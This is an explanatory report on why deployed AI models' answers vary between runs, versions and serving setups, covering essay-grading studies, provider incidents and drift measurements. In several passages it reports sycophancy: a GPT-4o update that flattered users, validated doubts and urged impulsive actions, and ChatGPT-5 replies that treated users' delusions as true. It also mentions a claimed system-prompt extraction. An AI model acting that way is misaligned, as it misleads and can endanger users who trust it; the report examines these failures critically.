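An ordinary chatbot does not show the tenant a probability. Agreement across fresh runs suggests that the question is far from the point where the model's verdict would change, but the verdict can still be wrong. On six of the seven sets of texts that Jev graded on rating scales, it made somewhat fewer errors when its confidence was high. On the seventh, essays by learners of English, its most confident verdicts were wrong as often as its least confident ones. How strongly unanimous runs support a factual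 answer is a separate question.

### Twelve essay graders

Essay grading lets researchers compare the variation between runs with the differences between judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays, nearly all of them three times, at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

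Sunkavalli split the variation in these scores into its sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57%, and differences in how severely judges scored overall accounted for 17%. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, beyond their differences in overall severity. Only 8% came from repeating the same judge on the same essay, and most of the rest came from differences between essay topics.

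That 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points between runs. Temperature caused much of this variation. When Sunkavalli reran 11 of the judges at temperature 0 on a sample of essays, the variation fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise further. Sunkavalli measures the benefit with a dependability score:

φ(k) = V_essay / (V_essay + V_run / k)

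V_essay is the variance between essays, V_run is the variance between repeated runs, and k is the number of runs averaged. In the study, V_essay averaged 13,716 and V_run averaged 1,877, which gives 13,716 / 15,593, or 0.88, for one run and 0.94 for an average of two. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two.

Averaging repeated runs does not correct a model's tendency to score harshly or leniently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 189 points below the human reference on average, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above it. Averaging a hundred runs of each would only give a more precise estimate of this 219-point gap. The human reference, which came from online correction services, is imperfect, but a different reference would not change the gap between the models.

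Agreement statistics can hide such differences in severity. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because subtracting the same number of points from every essay does not change a correlation. In a second set of 1,400 English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%. This is partly because 11 models were compared with only two people, but even after allowing for that, the models' severity varied at least eight times as much as the human raters'.

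### A new version is a different rater

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

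Variation between runs cannot explain these changes. A standard deviation of 43 points matters for one essay, but over 977 essays the differences largely cancel out and would move the average by only a point or two. All five changes exceeded the study's threshold for ruling out chance. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its average score drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

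The changes also have no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one release and much more severe in the next, so a school could not use the effect of one update to correct for the next. It would have to regrade a set of essays with the new version. In simulations based on the study's data, 20 essays graded by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest change, in Claude Opus, took about 100.

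Agreement with the human scores changed in four of the five pairs, sometimes for the better. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that a new version might shift the scores while agreeing with human graders as well as before, so that anyone who tracked only agreement would miss the change. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so the comparisons include any differences in how Amazon served the two versions. Each comparison is between models with different names, so the results don't measure drift under an unchanged name.

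A smaller study found an even sharper contrast between runs and versions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had models assess peer reviews, the reports in which scientists evaluate one another's papers. The judge labeled each review as impression-like, analytical, mixed or non-evaluative, and gave its reasoning a score from 1 to 5. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on a fixed set of 100 reviews, then compared it with GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same prompt throughout:

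| Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with | Same label | Kappa (labels) | Alpha (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| itself, second run | 84% | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed more closely with another company's model than with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version from its own family. For example, it labeled short reviews non-evaluative more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. These results cover only one pair of versions, released about a year apart, and each comparison used only 76 to 85 usable reviews. They don't show that versions of a model generally differ more than models from different companies do.

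The study also shows that a change in the prompt can be mistaken for instability in the judge. Chen and colleagues had earlier measured a kappa of only 0.09, which they traced to a revision of the prompt. When they kept the prompt fixed, the same judge's two runs reached a kappa of 0.77.

### Steadier choices across OpenAI's generations

New versions can also differ in how consistently they answer. Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, an average of 10. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. Each model faced each of the 11 choices 50 times at temperature 1.0.

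The researchers used these choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble. Someone who dislikes risk might accept 7 tokens in place of a gamble worth 10 on average. The researchers measured stability as the standard deviation of this estimate across repeated runs, so a lower number means steadier choices.

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. The standard deviation fell with every generation in every size, except between the mini versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones of the same generation, the opposite of what Biskupski and Kleber found. The two results need not conflict. At temperature 1.0, steadiness depends mostly on the probability of a model's most likely option, which may be higher in larger models. At temperature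 0, an answer can change only when the top options are nearly tied.

Among the recent models from four companies, the standard deviation was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. By the paper's own figures, Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the text describes it as substantially more stable than the others. Its standard deviation was still only about 3% of the gamble's average value.

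Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate. Multiplying 20 tokens by 50% gives 10 every time, while an intuitive preference for safety may vary. In support of this idea, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as neutral toward risk. Early models also came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or were shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

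This remains a hypothesis, because many other things changed between the generations. The trend also comes from one simple gamble with an obvious formula. Grading an essay or deciding whether faded paint is ordinary wear and tear has no such formula, so models may not have become equally steady at those tasks.

Models can also be steady without calculating the average payoff. In some of the more realistic scenarios, a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. The models then chose more cautiously than the average payoff would justify, but rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. Their choices changed considerably more in scenarios that left it unclear whether to maximize a quantity or show restraint. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is steady when the situation leads it to apply a single rule, whichever rule that is.

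## How a deployed model changes while its name stays the same

A school that switches its essay grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 knows that the model has changed. But answers can also change while the model's name stays the same, and users may get no warning.

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a fixed file, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same copy, and that the temperature had not changed. He said Anthropic saw no place "where drift could happen" (reply reproduced in Willison, 2024). In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic published accounts of faults outside the model file that had made Claude's answers worse.

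The table lists the parts of a deployed system, from the weights outward. Pinning a snapshot means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of an alias.

| Layer | What a change can do to answers | Does pinning a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shift the probability of any verdict, and the tone | Yes |
| Numerical precision, compiler and hardware | Flip near-tied tokens or, if there is a fault, produce wrong ones | No |
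| Request routing | Send some questions to a differently configured server | No |
| System prompt | Change the length, tone and emphasis | No, but API developers write their own |
| Default reasoning effort | Lengthen or shorten the working before an answer | No, but API developers can choose a level |
| Conversation memory | Remove or rewrite what the model has from earlier turns | No, but API developers can manage the history themselves |
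| Search and tools | Supply different documents or actions | No, but API developers can supply their own |

The tenant, who uses a public chatbot, can't pin a snapshot and has little control over the other layers.

### New weights under the old name

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had already released five major updates to the model since its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. Each update involved further training. In one stage, the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and the weights change so that highly rated kinds of reply become more likely.

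The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It would probably have been more likely to agree with a tenant who wrote "The landlord can't do this, right?", whether or not the tenant was correct about the law.

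The new version had generally done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. The user trial was a poor way to catch sycophancy, because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training are likely to do the same in a trial.

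OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

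Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency repair, so these differences don't show that the prompt caused the problem.

A developer who had pinned an earlier snapshot of GPT-4o would have kept the old weights throughout. OpenAI still revises models after launch. In the system card, or safety report, released with GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI notes that the comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

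### Faults in precision, compilers and hardware

A fault in the serving hardware or software can do much more than flip near-tied tokens. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of its problems that summer, describes two faults that appeared on the TPUs in late August.

One problem was a configuration error in software meant to speed up the servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies and syntax errors appeared in code. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

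The other fault was in the choice of the next token. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPUs' processors work natively in FP32. The compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Different parts of the software could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the candidates.

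In December 2024, Anthropic saw tokens disappear at temperature 0 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper problem. The TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

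Losing the top token can have a large effect. In the earlier example, "The landlord" continues with "may" in 40% of runs, "cannot" in 35% and "must" in 25%. If "may" drops out, the other two share all the probability, so "cannot" rises to 58% and "must" to 42%. The tenant's chance of a yes falls from 40% to zero, even though the weights still give "may" the highest probability.

This fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

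Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because the servers were running the right weights. Where a developer had bought access mattered more. According to McAllister, neither TPU fault affected other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The same model could therefore produce corrupted text through Anthropic's own API but not through Amazon's.

OpenAI found smaller faults of this kind in Codex, its programming tool. In October 2025, after weeks of complaints, a team spent a week looking for causes. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI stopped using it. The team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The bug made replies switch to another language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

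Providers also keep changing this layer to save money. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the kernels, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol had also improved the small draft model that proposes tokens for the main model to check. If the new software is correct, it should change answers no more than ordinary rounding does. OpenAI has released a tool called FpSan to help check the kernels.

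### Requests sent to the wrong server

Anthropic's routing fault began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version that could read inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour of August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

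Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests, because most users send more than one request. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. As with the TPU faults, the rate varied by platform. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange usually went there too. If the system had routed each message independently during the worst hour, 83% of users who sent ten messages would have had at least one misrouted (1 − 0.84¹⁰). With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of them would have had all ten misrouted and the rest none, so one user could have seen constant problems while a colleague with the same model and settings saw none.

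Sticky routing also makes repeated answers less informative. If the tenant asks again and the question goes to the same misconfigured server, the same problem affects both answers.

### Instructions and reasoning effort

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a later set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The models had not changed, and developers who used the API directly were unaffected.

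One of the changes was to Claude Code's system prompt. Because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, Anthropic released it on April 16 with an added instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

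Anthropic also changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. On March 4, the company lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

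Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, so the default determined how much reasoning they got. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Developers who use the API can avoid this kind of change by specifying an effort level in each request.

OpenAI made similar reversals in July 2026. The newsletter *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (2026), citing a post by Sottiaux on X, reports that the company rolled back experiments with reasoning effort. The company also reversed an increase in context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once, because the increase had used up more of customers' allowances than intended. Version 0.144.2 of Codex restored an earlier prompt for its automatic reviewer after a newer one caused problems. The newsletter advises developers to record the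 prompt, effort level, routing and tool settings along with the model's name.

### What the model keeps from earlier turns

In a long conversation, the product controls how much of the earlier exchange is sent to the model with each new message. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has a record of why it made each change to a program.

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it cleared reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code cleared even the reasoning from the current turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen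 its approach. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd tool choices.

Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The company calls such interrupted sessions a corner case, but they may be common among heavy users. Willison (2026) often leaves sessions for an hour or more and had 11 of them open when writing about the incident.

Products also shorten long conversations through compaction, in which the model summarizes the exchange so far and continues from the summary. Tibo reports that Codex did worse in tests the more often it compacted a session, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Average quality could therefore fall even if the model stayed the same.

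Good memory handling can improve a model's performance. In 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, using two harnesses, the programs that run a model and manage its context. The model scored roughly three times as high and produced about a sixth as many tokens with the harness that kept earlier reasoning and used compaction as it did with the other. These puzzles take many steps, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would answer a single question in a new conversation.

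However, ChatGPT can store information about a user and draw on it in new conversations, and OpenAI says this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. If the tenant has complained about the landlord in an earlier chat, asking again in a new one may not count as an independent run.

### Search results and tools

If a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it finds, and the web can change even when the model snapshot is pinned. For the tenant's second question, the chatbot might find a landlords' association's page instead of the government page it found for the first.

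OpenAI's Codex investigation shows that many changes to the prompts and tools around a model have little effect on average results. The team found that neither enabling web search nor two months of prompt changes had made Codex worse. An improvement to the file-editing tool did not change scores but reduced token use by about 10%.

The team also compared the exact tokens that different versions of its API had sent to the model over several months. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools and concluded that they did not affect performance. Individual answers may still have changed, because any small difference in a prompt can change an answer.

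Some changes come from users. Tibo notes that people were connecting more outside tools to Codex over time, and recommends keeping setups simple. The team investigated the complaints, found no single large cause, and attributed them to a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the product.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic deployed the first fix for its routing fault on September 4, 2025, 30 days after the fault began. The Claude Code problems lasted from March 4 to April 20, 2026, although Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. By contrast, OpenAI recognized the problem with GPT-4o within two days of completing the rollout. That update reached all of the model's ChatGPT users and visibly changed the tone of everyday replies, whereas each of the Claude faults affected only some requests.

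A fault that affects few requests barely changes overall user feedback. Suppose users dislike 5% of normal answers and 20% of answers from a misconfigured server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the share of disliked answers rises from 5% to 5.12%. Even if 16% of requests go there, the share reaches only 7.4%. Anthropic says the early reports in 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

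In late August 2025, three faults were active at once and caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the pattern harder to recognize. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. On September 9, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two separate bugs as resolved, but three days later the company found that the second had also affected Opus 3.

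The same thing happened in April 2026, when Anthropic restored high reasoning effort on April 7, but the memory bug lasted until April 10 and the length limit began on April 16. A user who noticed no improvement after April 7 could easily have concluded that reasoning effort was not the problem.

Anthropic's tests also missed the faults. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a test that checks only the final result may not detect them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. The published test for the compiler fault only printed its output for someone to read.

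The 2026 memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, one by hiding it in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

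After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. The length limit still passed several weeks of testing the following April. Anthropic has since said it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. OpenAI had already moved its employees to the public setup during the Codex investigation. It also began tracing complaints to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

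### Whether providers make models worse on purpose

Users who notice worse answers often suspect that the provider is saving money. McAllister gives Anthropic's reply: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026, the company repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models.

In March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, knowing from its own tests that results would be slightly worse. It can still say that it didn't degrade the model, because it changed a setting in the product, told users and let them change it back. But a user who missed the message would have received worse answers because of that decision.

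Outsiders can confirm parts of these accounts. Users could see the Chinese characters, the new effort setting and the changes in later versions of Codex, whose releases are public. During the 2025 faults, a developer could have sent the same prompts to Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic and Bedrock and compared the results. But figures such as 0.8% and 16% come from the company's own logs, and outsiders can't inspect the weights or the routing.

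These accounts are some evidence of good faith, since the companies admit embarrassing mistakes and their explanations fit many of the symptoms users had reported. However, the accounts cover only the incidents that a company found and chose to explain, and their level of detail varies. OpenAI (2026) published a formal report with the cause and exact times of an outage on July 25, 2026 that lasted about an hour and a half in total. But that month's reversals on reasoning effort, which could have changed answers without producing any error message, became known through a post on X.

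Sottiaux had also acknowledged in May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours (Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, 2026). On October 27, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a possible problem with 6.1 Sol in the API but gave no cause. On a status page, "degraded performance" can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers.

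Repeated tests from outside can show that a model's answers have changed, but not why. A lower-precision numerical format, a compiler fault and a routing error might all lower the same score by the same amount, and only the provider has the records needed to tell them apart.

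## Measured drift in deployed models, 2023 to 2026

The best-known measurement of drift concerns prime numbers. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June of that year. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the result seemed to confirm their suspicion.

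The final version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports a smaller fall than the first, from 84.0% to 51.1%, because the test changed. The first version used 500 prime numbers, and the final version added 500 composite numbers.

### A lost ability or a changed default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had criticized the first version in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. If the right answer is always "prime", they argued, the test cannot distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that has changed its default guess. The table compares GPT-4 with two imaginary models that don't look at the number at all:

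| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

Switching from the first imaginary model to the second lowers the score from 100% to 0% on primes alone, but leaves it at 50% on the balanced test. The June version of GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the second imaginary model. The 70.4% March score on composites is inferred from the other two figures in that row rather than published, and it assumes that the results on primes carried over from the first version.

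Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test with 500 composite numbers. The March version labeled almost all of them prime, and the June version labeled almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions of both models were equally bad at the task and only guessing.

The final figures only partly support this. A model that had switched from always guessing one answer to always guessing the other would have scored 50% both times, but GPT-4 scored 84% in March. It answered "prime" for 97.6% of the primes and 29.6% of the composites, a gap of 68 percentage points that shrank to about 2 by June.

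The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a prime factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize many easy composites, but it defaulted to "prime" when the factors were large.

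The prompt told the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so and wrote 638 characters on average. In June, it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four characters, enough for a yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a fall of 8.6 points instead of 33.

Even in March, the steps were unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a reply that lists every possible divisor of 19,997 and then labels it prime without doing any of the divisions. In another reply, GPT-4 wrongly gave a remainder for 4,323 divided by 3, which is exactly 1,441. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March replies by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

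Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, what it does with a particular one. Capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models, and companies don't repeat it for a model already in use. Fine-tuning costs much less and happens regularly. It shapes behavior, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. A model's behavior should therefore drift far more than its capabilities. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that the GPT-4 results showed no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it.

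This reasoning assumes that the name stays attached to one pre-trained model. An alias such as "chat-latest" can switch to a new model, and then abilities can change as well as behavior. The distinction is also less useful to users than to researchers, because a tenant who always words the deposit question the same way gets the new behavior, even if a different prompt would have produced the old answer.

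### Formatting, refusals and noise in the same study

Several other large changes in the 2023 study came from the format of the answers. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for only the code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version added the marks that chat windows use to display code, which made the programs invalid. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March, but software that ran the June replies directly would have broken.

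In another test, the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized the first letter, an even smaller change that a person would hardly notice. In a third test, GPT-4 worked inside a program that looked up facts on Wikipedia, and its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form the program could not read.

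A change in how often a model declines to answer can also look like a change in its opinions or knowledge. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 public opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. In one example, the March answer was that the United States would become less important in the world, and the June reply was that the model had no personal opinions.

GPT-3.5 continued to answer nearly all the poll questions, and 27% of its answers changed between March and June. To see how much of this was noise, the researchers also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, an average of 4.9%. By Ning and Li's formula for excess change, about 22 of the 27 percentage points are due to the change of version. The temperature was 0.1, and the noise would probably have been greater at higher settings.

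Average scores can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's replies over time and found performance shifts mostly below 5% on common benchmarks, though many individual answers may still have changed.

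The study compared two dated snapshots, so a developer who had pinned the March version would have seen none of these changes. The researchers could not explain the changes because, as James Zou told Fortune (2023), they didn't know how the model or its training data had changed. He said their main message was that drift happens and needs continuous monitoring. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Matei Zaharia confirmed that the team was not accusing OpenAI of deliberately making the model worse.

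### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a reversal in how ChatGPT-5 treated users who were losing touch with reality. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark, such as one in which a person who has slept for two hours writes that elevators stop at the floors they think of. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be trusting and open to strange ideas.

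A grader (GPT-5 for the comparison over time) marked harmful behaviors in each reply, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. It rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. SpiralBench's own results from mid-August 2025, shortly after ChatGPT-5 came out, showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, they found more helpful behavior than harmful. They describe the October gap as about as large as the one in August, but human graders who scored the October conversations put it at about 2.6 to 1.

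ChatGPT-4o served as a control and went through the same process. Its results stayed roughly the same between the two dates. If the simulated user or the grader had changed, its scores would probably have moved too. With only 14 conversations per model on each date, the exact ratios are uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

The API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" was an alias for the snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. The test therefore shows that the model behind the name behaved differently, not that a fixed snapshot changed.

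OpenAI had in fact updated the model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update on October 3 aimed to make ChatGPT's default model better at recognizing and supporting people in distress. The company compared the August 15 and October 3 versions:

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
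| Acceptable replies to signs of unhealthy emotional dependence | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers to short factual questions | 46% | 44% |

The update is a likely explanation for the reversal, since both the date and the behavior fit. Behavior clearly changed with the update, while factual ability hardly did. OpenAI built the first two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they overstate the change in an average conversation.

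OpenAI published these figures on October 27, more than three weeks after the update. A researcher who ran the test in between would have seen a reversal with no published measurements to explain it. OpenAI has announced many other updates that left the model's name unchanged, often describing them in general terms. In August 2024, it wrote that it would like to say exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed but was still researching how to measure and describe such differences. In June 2025, it withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini after less than a week because it had detected more flagged content through its monitoring.

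Both tests of ChatGPT-5 ran through the API, which can behave differently from the chatbot. In October, human graders gave ChatGPT-4o an average harmful-behavior score of 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat window. Kirgis and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much the chatbot people were using had changed since August.

### The GPT-4o effect that vanished in June 2026

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a change in the model served under the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If the change was real, pinning a snapshot did not protect a researcher from a complete reversal of results.

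In the experiment, an AI agent chose among 11 ways of approaching a task, such as solving it step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one produced by a fixed method. A win increased the weight of the chosen approach, so the agent became more likely to use it again, and a loss reduced the weight. Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one type of task carried over to another, and measured this with a coupling coefficient:

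γ = ‖w_AB − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖

Here w_B is the vector of weights after training on task type B alone, and w_AB is the vector after training on A and then B. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If training on A first makes no difference, γ is zero.

In May 2026, γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs from text tasks to visual ones, with all runs between 0.74 and 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same procedure and model name, and γ was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation.

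The exact zeros are a reason to doubt this. The agent picked its approaches partly at random, and the model writing its answers ran at a temperature of 0.7. Even if GPT-4o had lost all its preferences, two separate rounds of training should have ended with slightly different weights. Weights that never moved would produce an exact zero, for example because the software could not obtain or read GPT-4o's verdicts. The paper excludes another GPT-4o result as a "data artifact" because it showed completely even weights and zero accuracy.

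Results with other evaluators support the same conclusion. With one Qwen model, 83% of 30 runs gave exactly zero and the average was 0.187, so the other five runs must have averaged about 1.1, nearly as high as GPT-4o in May. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, 29 of 30 runs gave zero and the other must have been close to 1. A program that either works or fails would produce this all-or-nothing pattern, whereas weaker preferences in the evaluators would be expected to produce values in between.

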